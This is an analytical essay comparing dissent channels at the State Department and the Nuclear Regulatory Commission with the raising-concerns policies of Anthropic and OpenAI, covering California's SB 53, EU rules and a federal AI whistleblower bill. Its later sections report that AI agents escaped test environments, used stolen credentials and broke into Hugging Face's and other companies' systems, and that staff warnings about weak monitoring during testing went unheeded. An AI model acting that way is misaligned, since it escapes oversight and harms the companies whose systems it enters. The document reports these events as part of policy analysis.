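In 1970, more than 50 Foreign Service officers signed a letter opposing the American invasion of Cambodia, and someone leaked it to the press. *The State Department Dissent Channel* recounts that President Nixon called a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the department fire the signers, but the department did not. This insiders' account is by Sara Berndt, a State Department historian, and Holly Holzer, a diplomat who used to oversee the channel.

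In February 1971, the State Department told officers that they could submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty". Staff at the consulate in Dhaka did so in April, in a telegram urging Washington to intervene against the Pakistani army's violence in what is now Bangladesh. Archer Blood, the consul general, authorized the telegram, but it did not change American policy. After it became public, Blood lost his post and went to work in the personnel office, according to a congressional aide in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Interview of Salman Ahmed* (2024).

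The State Department issued its first instructions for submitting dissents in November 1971, but they did not require the department to act on the dissents. The chair of the Open Forum, a volunteer association of younger officers, objected. The group wanted one office to distribute each dissent to senior officials and respond to its recommendations. When the department formally created the Dissent Channel in April 1972, it gave this job to its Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary on long-term strategy.

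### Who may write and who must reply

Salman Ahmed, who became director of the Policy Planning Staff in January 2021, explained the rules to the committee. Any US citizen on the staff of the State Department or the Agency for International Development may use the channel, but contractors may not. Authors need nobody's approval to send a message. If they show it to their ambassador, the ambassador must have it sent promptly, even if he or she disagrees with it. The channel is only for disagreements about foreign policy, and employees report fraud and abuse to the inspector general.

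Each message goes to the secretary, two deputies and the under secretary for political affairs. Ahmed's staff consulted a message's authors before showing it to anyone else, and usually removed their names. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* lists deadlines of two working days for acknowledging a message and 30 to 60 working days for a substantive reply. Ahmed said that most replies were on time, and that Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, read every message and approved every reply.

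Under the department's rules, anyone who punishes an author or reveals the author's identity to unauthorized people may face penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal and, in rare cases, prosecution. The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1998) already contained such a rule. Ahmed had never seen retaliation but had heard of cases. Retaliation could be hard to prove, because a diplomat who fails to get a good posting seldom knows exactly why.

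Few people use the channel. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's retired files from 1972 to 2017, an average of almost nine a year, with a peak of 33 in 1977. Some dissenters oppose a policy, while others accept it but object to how the department carries it out. *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (Bird, 1984) describes a diplomat in Geneva who protested that opposing every increase in United Nations spending was often counterproductive. The low numbers could mean that diplomats settle most disagreements in ordinary memos and meetings, as Berndt and Holzer believe, or that they think sending a message is useless or risky.

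### The cable from Kabul

On 13 July 2021, 23 US embassy staff in Kabul sent a dissent cable about the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Washington Times (2021). The text is classified, so the public knows it only through press accounts and testimony. Political Wire's *Confidential Cable Warned of Afghanistan Collapse* (2021) quotes the Journal as reporting that the staff feared Kabul could fall soon after 31 August, the deadline for American troops to leave. A source told NBC that they asked for an airlift and firmer language about Taliban atrocities (NBC Bay Area, 2021).

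Ahmed said he read the cable the day it arrived and made sure that senior officials received it. The ACLJ, a conservative legal group that accuses those officials of ignoring the warning, quotes an internal email that supports him on this point. With the authors' permission, he shared the cable with the envoy negotiating with the Taliban and with the envoy's deputy. The authors received a reply within seven days, and Ahmed got a message thanking him for it.

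The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August, 33 days after the cable. On the normal schedule, the reply would have been due between 24 August and early October.

The day after the cable arrived, the White House announced an operation to relocate Afghans who had worked for the United States. But Ahmed said the government had been discussing the operation well before then and could not have launched it in 24 hours. He did credit the cable with leading his office to start thinking about the legal and political consequences of a Taliban takeover.

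Daniel Smith, the ambassador who led the department's later review of the withdrawal, read the cable and thought it added little to concerns officials were already hearing elsewhere. Sputnik News, a Russian state agency, reported in *Cable From US Embassy in Kabul Did Not Warn of Govt. Collapse* (2021) that Blinken told the Senate the cable had not predicted a collapse before the Americans left. Both Blinken and Ahmed had an interest in showing that they had handled the warning well. Even by their account, the duty to answer led to a quick reply but did not have any clear effect on the evacuation.

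### Whether messages change policy

Berndt and Holzer write that dissent messages have led to policy reviews, shifted timelines and influenced how leaders thought about a problem years later. They also say recent messages have prompted new policies, but those messages are classified, so outsiders can't check the claim. The declassified messages are at least 35 years old. Some seem prescient, such as those on the Mobutu regime in Zaire, but a correct prediction doesn't show that anyone acted on it.

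POGO's *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a watchdog group's review of dissent channels at six federal agencies, found few public cases in which a dissent led to change or serious reconsideration. Secrecy may hide some successes, but an organization that wanted staff to trust its channel could publish the share of messages that changed a decision without revealing what they were about.

### The channel in 2025 and 2026

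The channel still appears to exist formally. The State Department's rules on public statements mention it, and the department's recruitment page says that employees can dissent internally but must defend official policy in public, and that those who cannot do so may consider resigning. It is unclear how many messages diplomats sent through the channel in 2025 and 2026, or how quickly they received replies.

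Conditions for dissent at the State Department look poor. The number of senior diplomats fell from about 1,200 in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says*. Heckman (2026) reports in *Shrinking diplomatic workforce fears career expertise being sidelined by political leadership* that about 97 percent of respondents to a survey by the diplomats' union said morale had declined at their workplace. Low morale can have many causes, and unhappy diplomats may be more likely to answer such a survey.

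Officials reportedly asked diplomats seeking promotion how they had voted, which would be a more direct threat to dissent. The department denies the reports. The Steady State (2026), a group of former national security officials, called for an inquiry in *The Steady State Asks State Department Office of Inspector General to Investigate*. It quoted one former ambassador as saying that diplomats "now feel afraid to tell Washington the truth". The Dissent Channel offers these diplomats limited protection, because it hides authors' names from most of the department but not from the secretary and the deputies.

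### Two routes at the NRC

NRC employees can object to a draft still under staff review through a non-concurrence, and to an established agency position through a differing professional opinion (DPO), according to an NRC overview. In both cases, the agency expects employees to talk to their supervisor first.

An NRC employee who refuses to endorse a draft can explain why on a form. The employee's supervisor adds comments, and the agency then records its evaluation and the outcome. According to the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process*, employees can attach their objections to the draft as it moves up for approval, so the manager who signs it can read them.

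A DPO leads to a more formal review, in which a panel of at least three people examines the objection and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can nominate only one member. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* notes that this limit prevents the employee's sympathizers from having a majority. An employee who disagrees with the decision can appeal. A review panel recommended this step in an NRC presentation (2002).

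| | Dissent Channel | Non-concurrence | Differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can dispute | Foreign policy, or how the department carries it out | A draft document | An established position |
| Who examines the objection | The Policy Planning Staff, with the responsible offices | The supervisor and managers | A panel of at least three |
| What the author receives | A reply approved by senior officials | A written response, if the author wants one | A senior manager's written decision |
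| Appeal | None in Ahmed's account | The author can file a DPO once the position is final | Yes |
| Can outsiders read it? | Rarely, and usually decades later | Sometimes | Sometimes, within weeks |

NRC staff don't use these routes often either. The overview charts filings from 2007 to 2019, and the axis for non-concurrences goes up only to 25 a year. The overview does not give the share of filings that changed an outcome, which would be the most useful number for judging whether the routes work.

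### A dispute over reactor cooling

After a pipe breaks in some reactors, loose insulation and other debris can clog the strainers that supply water to the emergency cooling pumps. The NRC called this problem Generic Safety Issue 191. In 2008 an employee named Architzel filed a DPO about the staff's plan to close the issue. The dates below come from the NRC's list of case documents and from *Ad Hoc Review Panel* (Leeds 2008), the memo that appointed the panel.

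| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 October 2008 | Architzel files a nine-page DPO, and the NRC accepts it the same day |
| 16 October 2008 | The case goes to Eric Leeds, who heads the office that regulates reactors |
| 4 November 2008 | Leeds appoints three panel members |
| 19 March 2009 | The panel sends Leeds a 12-page report |
| 27 May 2009 | Leeds sends Architzel a six-page decision |
| 9 July 2009 | The case is under appeal |

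The decision took 233 days. The directive in force, NRC (2004), set a limit of 120 days but allowed extensions for complex cases. The appeal suggests that Leeds did not accept all of Architzel's arguments.

Leeds both chose the panel and made the decision, so the dispute stayed within one manager's authority until the appeal. But he had to consider a report from three named colleagues and explain his decision in writing. Israeli military intelligence had a weaker check in 2023, when it let the desk responsible for an assessment review its own work.

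The NRC sometimes publishes the reasoning behind its decisions on DPOs. In 2017, NRC staff filed DPOs against the agency's approval of a nuclear plant owner's requests. The panel reported on 5 June, the manager decided on 28 June, and the NRC published the DPOs, the report and the decision on 21 July, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

### Fear of using the routes

The NRC has known for decades that fear might keep employees from using these routes. In 2001, it set up the review panel that later recommended an appeal. The NRC lists four senior managers and a union representative among the panel's appointees. The panel also called for steps to reduce fear of retaliation and proposed recognizing employees specifically for filing a DPO, presumably to show that the agency valued dissent.

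The NRC Office of the Inspector General later audited the non-concurrence process and recommended regular, comprehensive assessments of it. The office has since closed the recommendation, which normally means it was satisfied with the agency's response. In POGO's broader review, many federal employees said they feared retaliation and considered dissent channels a waste of time. Among those who had used a channel, some had faced or feared reprisals, while others said nobody had retaliated.

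The NRC cannot easily measure how many of its employees stay silent out of fear. A survey of people who filed an objection would miss everyone who decided not to. The agency would have to ask all its staff whether they had wanted to object to something in the past year and, if so, what they did.

### What the duty to answer achieves

The main effect of the State Department's duty to answer is that a junior diplomat who follows the rules can be fairly sure the secretary's closest advisers will see the message. But the Policy Planning Staff can meet that duty with a courteous letter explaining that officials have already considered the point.

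At the NRC, somebody has to examine the objection and decide whether it is right. This probably makes a bad argument harder to defend, since a manager who overrules the panel has to do so in writing. The process also takes longer and uses more staff time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, recommends that the agency keep matching its response to the safety significance of the issue. That is sensible as long as the manager whose decision is in dispute doesn't judge how significant the issue is. The NRC (2023) had already introduced a faster process for resolving differing professional opinions (DPOs).

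Neither agency has to change its mind, and it would be a mistake to require that, because dissenters are often wrong.

### Whether channels absorb dissent

One objection to dissent channels is that they defuse disagreement. Employees who might have gone to the press instead write a confidential memo, get a polite reply and return to work, while their leaders can say they welcome debate. The history of the State Department's Dissent Channel partly supports this objection. The department created the channel after a protest reached the newspapers, and the first instructions stressed keeping dissent "in-house". The Foreign Service Journal (2011) argues that the Nixon administration promoted the channel to improve its own reputation.

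Confidentiality can also keep dissenters from finding the kind of ally who helped Asch's subjects, because a diplomat with doubts may never learn that a colleague has already written about the same problem. Ahmed told the committee that a good culture of dissent would ideally lead to more ordinary cables that openly mention disagreement, rather than more use of the channel.

Defenders can answer that a channel creates a dated record that others can use later. Because the diplomats in Kabul wrote their warning down, investigators could ask who had read it and what they did next. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and its senior Democrat eventually read both the cable and the State Department's reply. The committee's *Chairman McCaul Reads Afghanistan Dissent Channel Cable and State Response* describes this access as unprecedented.

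The NRC's records may be useful sooner. The agency is rewriting many of its rules under an executive order and has proposed dropping the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked for every non-concurrence and DPO about these changes, along with management's responses. An engineer who lost the argument inside the agency could therefore still influence the debate in Congress before all the rules are final.

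Colleagues can also use the records of a dissent. In the NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* (2014), managers had requested a rewrite of a document on next-generation reactors, and an employee objected. The employee proposed restoring the earlier version and adding three paragraphs from a previous non-concurrence.

A record of dissent does not prevent a disaster, however, and Congress began asking about the Kabul cable only after the city had fallen. Politicians can also use a leaked dissent to attack their opponents, which Berndt and Holzer think undermines the channel. Smith considered confidentiality vital, but the committee cites three former ambassadors who believe letting Congress read the cables would not discourage people from writing them.

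The objection therefore applies more to the State Department than to the NRC. A secret message that receives a secret reply can easily stay hidden for at least a few decades. When the NRC publishes the dissent, the panel's report and the decision, outsiders can judge the answer.

### Neither agency sells the product

The State Department earns nothing from a withdrawal, and the NRC doesn't own the reactors it regulates. If the NRC delays an approval because one of its engineers objects, the plant's owner bears most of the cost. But both agencies face political pressure. The diplomats in Kabul wrote about a withdrawal the president had already ordered, and NRC staff who object to the new rules are resisting changes that follow from an executive order.

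At an AI lab, the manager who answers a dissent about a release may own shares in the company and be responsible for launching the model on time. Leeds had no such stake in Architzel's case, but the NRC still provided an appeal. A lab that copied the NRC's process would have more reason to send appeals to someone whose pay does not depend on the release.

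## Channels for raising concerns at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for employees raising safety concerns. Each company has a channel for reporting that someone has broken a rule. OpenAI also accepts concerns from people who think a decision is dangerous even if it breaks no rule, but it doesn't require anyone to judge whether they are right. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a panel does this.

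### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

OpenAI (2026) says it opened an anonymous reporting line, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. The next month, The Information recounts, the company faced criticism for requiring departing employees to sign an agreement not to disparage it or lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

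In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the signers feared were not illegal. The signers asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

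Another dispute followed in July, when insiders warned that OpenAI's agreements seemed to make staff ask permission before talking to regulators. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI denied ever trying to block such reports and published its Raising Concerns Policy in October. OpenAI published the current version of the policy on 12 January 2026.

Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Anthropic published its reporting policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits it with being the first major AI company to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers at AI companies, and its founder, Karl Koch, co-wrote the article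 on Congress.

### The two policies side by side

OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently, so the table gives them separate columns. The Anthropic column combines the company's December 2025 policy with the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators | Employees, contractors and anyone else who provides services | The same people |
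| What counts | A suspected breach of the RSP | A breach of law or company policy, or a workplace hazard | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm |
| Who receives it | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance or several other teams | Colleagues in ordinary discussion, or Compliance |
| Anonymous route | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| If the recipient is the subject | The report goes to the president, and a board member must be among the recipients | OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the case | No separate rule |
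| Duty to respond | Investigate, and record the findings | Aim to acknowledge within two business days and normally give an update within 30 days | Review the concern and say when the review has ended |
| Regular public figures on use | No | No | No |

### Who receives a report at Anthropic

AIWI calls Anthropic's policy partial because it covers only the RSP. Other misconduct and breaches of law fall under policies that Anthropic had not published.

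At Anthropic, reports normally go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. The officer also approves decisions to develop and release models, so an employee who reports a skipped safety step could be reporting it to the executive who approved the release. Staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX.

Anthropic's RSP reduces this conflict by requiring at least one alternative recipient, an executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, the recipients must include a board member. The president can fill that role only while on the board.

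Anthropic has to investigate every report promptly and correct any problem it confirms. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and hears promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic may tell the public about such a breach but does not have to. The RSP does not require Anthropic to tell the employee who made the report what the investigation found.

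Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that discourages current employees, former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns. If an agreement contains a non-disparagement clause for some other reason, the person who signed it may reveal that the clause exists. Anthropic's promise would have ruled out the choice OpenAI gave Kokotajlo. But the RSP does not extend the promise to confidential information. A former employee can say that Anthropic's tests are inadequate, but might need to disclose confidential test results to convince anyone.

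### What OpenAI does with a safety concern

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is broader than Anthropic's. Its examples of AI safety concerns include gaps in the launch process, weak safeguards and new risks from a model's abilities. An employee does not have to show that anyone broke a rule.

OpenAI prefers that staff raise such concerns in ordinary meetings, because the people there know the context. Staff who are uncomfortable doing that, or think an issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance runs. Compliance then consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders or to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies.

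However, the stated goal of this review is to check whether "the right decision makers" are deciding with enough information. Compliance can therefore close a case by finding that the right people have already considered the matter. OpenAI says the process is not a formal investigation, and it sets no deadline for an answer.

OpenAI also asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether it involved good intentions, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it did, OpenAI writes, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." That is true, and a company could hardly function if it investigated every disagreement. But a group whose members share a mistaken assumption can easily believe it has met all three conditions.

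Compliance staff can exchange messages with an anonymous reporter through the Integrity Line, and OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify the person. The content of a report may still identify them. If only four people saw a worrying test result, their manager could guess who reported it.

The policy gives no alternative for someone whose safety concern involves Compliance, since both additional routes lead there. Transformer criticized the 2024 version because its channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. It is unclear whether Compliance is independent of the legal team.

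### Speaking outside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff may report to any authorized government body without telling the company first. The bodies OpenAI names include Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the California attorney general.

Talking to journalists is different, because OpenAI lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. An employee who discovers that a colleague has spoken to the press is supposed to report the colleague. Confidentiality agreements also forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. Staff have reason to be careful, since OpenAI fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" in October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

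An appendix for people covered by EU law extends protection to former employees, job applicants and shareholders, among others. It also explains that EU law may protect someone who goes public if the company or a regulator failed to act in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious, or if reporting to a regulator would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

OpenAI forbids retaliation and defines it broadly enough to include isolating someone who raised a concern. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some such exclusion is necessary, because raising a concern should not protect an employee from bad reviews. But a manager who wanted to punish a critic would probably describe the punishment as feedback or performance management.

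### Three test reports

Suppose three employees at each company want to raise a concern. One has found that a team skipped a safety evaluation, another thinks the company has misled the public, and the third believes the company's strategy is reckless even though everyone is following the rules.

| Concern | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A team skipped an evaluation | Covered if the RSP required the evaluation | Covered, but the deadlines apply only if OpenAI treats it as misconduct |
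| The company misled the public | Probably covered if the claim was in a risk report | Covered as misconduct if the claim broke a law or company policy |
| The strategy is reckless, but nobody broke a rule | Not covered | Accepted as a safety concern, without a ruling on whether it is correct |

Whether a skipped evaluation is a breach at Anthropic depends on what the company had promised. The current RSP requires regular risk reports but does not specify a detailed list of tests. It also describes the goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals rather than "hard commitments", so missing one is not a breach. Hiding the failure would be, because Anthropic has promised to report it. A flexible policy may be sensible when testing methods change quickly, but it leaves employees with fewer clear breaches to report.

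At OpenAI, how a concern is handled depends on whether the violation was intentional. The company lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models, as an example of an AI safety concern, but it counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. If a team skipped a test the framework requires on purpose, the engineer who reports it should therefore get an investigation and an update within 30 days, but if the team forgot, the engineer gets a review with no deadline. The engineer often won't know whether the team meant to skip the test until somebody investigates.

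It is less clear whether each policy covers misleading claims. Anthropic writes in the RSP that it intends its risk reports to be candid, so a seriously misleading passage in one would probably count as noncompliance. A misleading advertisement would fall under Anthropic's other policies. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policy explicitly covered misleading communications about AI capabilities. OpenAI selected the other four kinds of concern listed but not that one. OpenAI's 2026 policy does not list misleading public statements among its examples either, though one that broke the law would count as misconduct.

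Employees can only catch a misleading claim if they can see the evidence behind it. After the Opus 4.6 survey, for example, the participant whose missing answer Anthropic had counted as a no was well placed to object. The previous version of the RSP required Anthropic to share its unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July 2026, the required minimum has been 200 employees, less than 4 percent of a company of about 5,300. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company, and everyone with regular clearance still receives a version with minimal redactions.

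Anthropic's noncompliance channel does not cover an employee's concern that the company's strategy is reckless. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes two other internal channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The employee could post the concern in the forum, but Anthropic does not describe any duty to answer.

A more promising route is the feedback that Anthropic collects on drafts of its risk reports. Under the RSP, this feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and afterwards to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must explain in each report whether its models' benefits justify their risks, so an objection to the company's strategy would be relevant. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers' models already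 create, the board and the Trust must also approve the report, so an employee's comments could reach people with the power to block it.

This comes close to a dissent channel, but the RSP does not say which employees may comment, and it does not require anyone to answer them. Anthropic could let all staff submit comments and have the officer reply in writing to the main objections.

At OpenAI, the same employee can file a safety concern, because the definition includes risks to society. Compliance would ask whether the right people had chosen the strategy with enough information. If the chief executive and the board had chosen it after a long debate, the answer would be yes, and the case would probably end there. OpenAI warns employees that not every concern will be resolved to their complete satisfaction, because people can disagree about safety in good faith.

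### OpenAI's safety oversight bodies

Compliance can send a concern to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes as a group of leaders from across the company. The group reviews whether the safeguards are sufficient for models that reach the framework's High or Critical capability thresholds. It can recommend releasing a model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

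The other body is the board's Safety and Security Committee. Its original members included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and several senior employees. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a board member and Carnegie Mellon professor, would chair the committee and that Altman was no longer on it, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. These changes made the committee a better place to send a concern about the chief executive's decisions. But the policy gives employees no direct route to it, so a concern raised through Compliance gets there only if Compliance or senior leaders pass it on.

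It is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group records minority opinions. If its members voted five to four to recommend a release, leaders who received only the recommendation might not learn how close the vote had been. Israel's ministers were similarly unaware of the disagreement within military intelligence before the 1973 war. OpenAI could avoid this by letting any member attach a short dissent to a recommendation and sending it to both the leadership and the board's committee.

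### Whether employees can trust the channels

AIWI distinguishes between publishing a policy and publishing what happens when people use it. Useful figures would include the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and how often people who raise concerns face retaliation. A high share of anonymous reports, for example, might suggest that staff don't trust the company with their names.

Neither company publishes such figures regularly. Anthropic has committed to monitoring compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews, and AIWI notes that Anthropic informally gave METR some information about use of the channel. Because Anthropic already has to report to its board every quarter, publishing an annual total would take little extra work. The RSP also requires an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures. That review could check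 how Anthropic handled the reports without revealing who made them.

Evidence from finance gives employees some reason to be cautious about reporting concerns internally. AIWI cites SEC figures indicating that 75 percent of successful whistleblowers had first reported inside their company, compared with 95 percent of those in documented retaliation cases.

| First report | Whistleblowers | Retaliation cases | Rate |
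|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | 300 | 19 | 6.3 percent |
| Directly to the SEC | 100 | 1 | 1 percent |

On these assumptions, people who reported internally faced retaliation about six times as often. The true ratio could be quite different, because the two percentages describe different groups of people. Part of the difference also arises because a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. This supports anonymous channels as well as going straight to a regulator.

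### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Published policies are still the exception. AIWI found in December 2025 that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had published either nothing or only fragments. Google DeepMind would dispute this, since in the Future of Life Institute's survey it gave Google's public code of conduct as its policy. It also said it covered all five kinds of concern the survey listed, including violations of its safety framework and pressure to suppress concerns.

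xAI's answers describe much weaker protection. Its policy was not public and explicitly covered only violations of laws and regulations, so it would not help with a lawful but reckless strategy. It protected reports to outsiders only if they went to a competent regulator. The survey has no answers from Meta.

These are companies' descriptions of themselves, and the categories can make them look better than they are. OpenAI chose the option for "full" protection of external reports in a question that also mentioned accredited journalists and civil-society groups, but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. Such data also go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded in November that Anthropic had no public policy, and Anthropic published one the next month.

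How companies have treated critics may be more informative. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US National Labor Relations Board ruled that confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses at Meta were illegal. A British member of parliament said that Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director who wrote a book criticizing the company, faced a $50,000 fine each time she broke an order not to disparage it. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily. Koch told Transformer that an AI company he would not name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies.

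### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first US state law specifically to protect AI whistleblowers. It requires the largest AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal way to report concerns. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. In the cases it covers, the law therefore sets the deadline that OpenAI's policy lacks for safety concerns.

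California's AI whistleblower law covers fewer people and cases than the companies' policies do. It protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed such a risk might not qualify. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

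Employees who do qualify can report a specific and substantial danger to the public, but only if it comes from a "catastrophic" risk. Sayidali and colleagues give the threshold as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects reports that a company has violated SB 53, although their paper describes catastrophic-risk reports as the only safety disclosures it protects. The protection for reporting violations matters for two of the three test reports, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

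Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and calls the RSP voluntary. Skipping a test could violate the RSP but not the framework, so an employee who correctly reported it through the RSP channel might still not be covered by SB 53. Anthropic says in its policy that it considers internal reports of RSP noncompliance legally protected from retaliation. AIWI wants the company to clarify which law it means.

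### Protection in Europe

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower protections have covered people who report breaches of its AI Act. The EU had already opened a secure tool for reporting such breaches before that date. Companies covered by the EU's rules must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers gives yearly reminders to staff about the whistleblower policy as one example of a healthy approach to risk.

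The protections cover a wider range of people than California's, but they still concern breaches of law. They would help an employee in Dublin who learned that a lab had hidden a legally required test result. They would do less for a colleague who thought the AI Act was too weak. It is less clear how far they help someone who works for a lab in San Francisco.

### The federal bill

No federal law specifically protects employees who warn about AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties, and the Senate referred it to the committee responsible for labor. Legisletter's page on the bill, *S. 1792*, lists no later action, although 22 groups had written to the labor committee's chairman in favor of it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

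In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment also covers contractors. Lawmakers were still arguing about other parts of the bill on 12 November (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*), and it is unclear whether the final version will include the whistleblower amendment.

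Other proposals could remove state protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override them. Whether SB 53's whistleblower rules would survive depends on the final wording.

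Grassley's bill would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate how this differs from current law with a recent case in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had seen the danger beforehand and warned the government, it is unclear whether current law would have protected them. The bill would protect them as long as they reasonably believed the danger existed.

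An employee who believes that a lab's whole strategy is reckless might still struggle to qualify under the law, because "we are helping to start a race that could end in disaster" may not count as a specific danger. The employee would probably have to connect the objection to a particular model, safeguard or decision. For example, "this model can break out of its test environment" describes a specific danger.

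## Dismissals and resignations over safety at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, reportedly for sharing information with an outside research group. Whistleblower laws and company policies give little protection to employees who discuss safety with such a group, which is neither their employer nor a government body. About three weeks before the dismissals, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest at the race to build more powerful AI.

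### From the Hugging Face break-in to Anthropic's listing

Both events followed a summer of incidents. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. ABC News reported that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that Anthropic's models had also escaped from internal tests and hacked companies.

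| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the escapes; employees of several AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement on slowing AI development |
| Late August | METR publishes its report on the Hugging Face break-in |
| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promises independent evaluators continuing access like that of an employee |
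| 1 October | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni |
| 8 October | The three publish a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies |
| 9 October | OpenAI defends the dismissals on X |
| 29 October | Twenty House Democrats write to Altman about the dismissals |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |

Korbak studied how well people can follow a model's reasoning from its chain of thought. He was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in. Balesni also worked on that investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

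### Warnings before the break-in

House Democrats led by Representative Greg Casar, citing The New York Times, wrote in their letter that two employees had told executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

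This account is third-hand, and the executives may remember the exchange differently. If accurate, it is unusually direct evidence that a lab overruled its own employees to protect a release date. The two employees had raised their concern with the people responsible, as OpenAI's written policy recommends, and those people gave a reason for rejecting it. A reviewer who checked only whether the right people had decided with enough information could have closed the case at that point.

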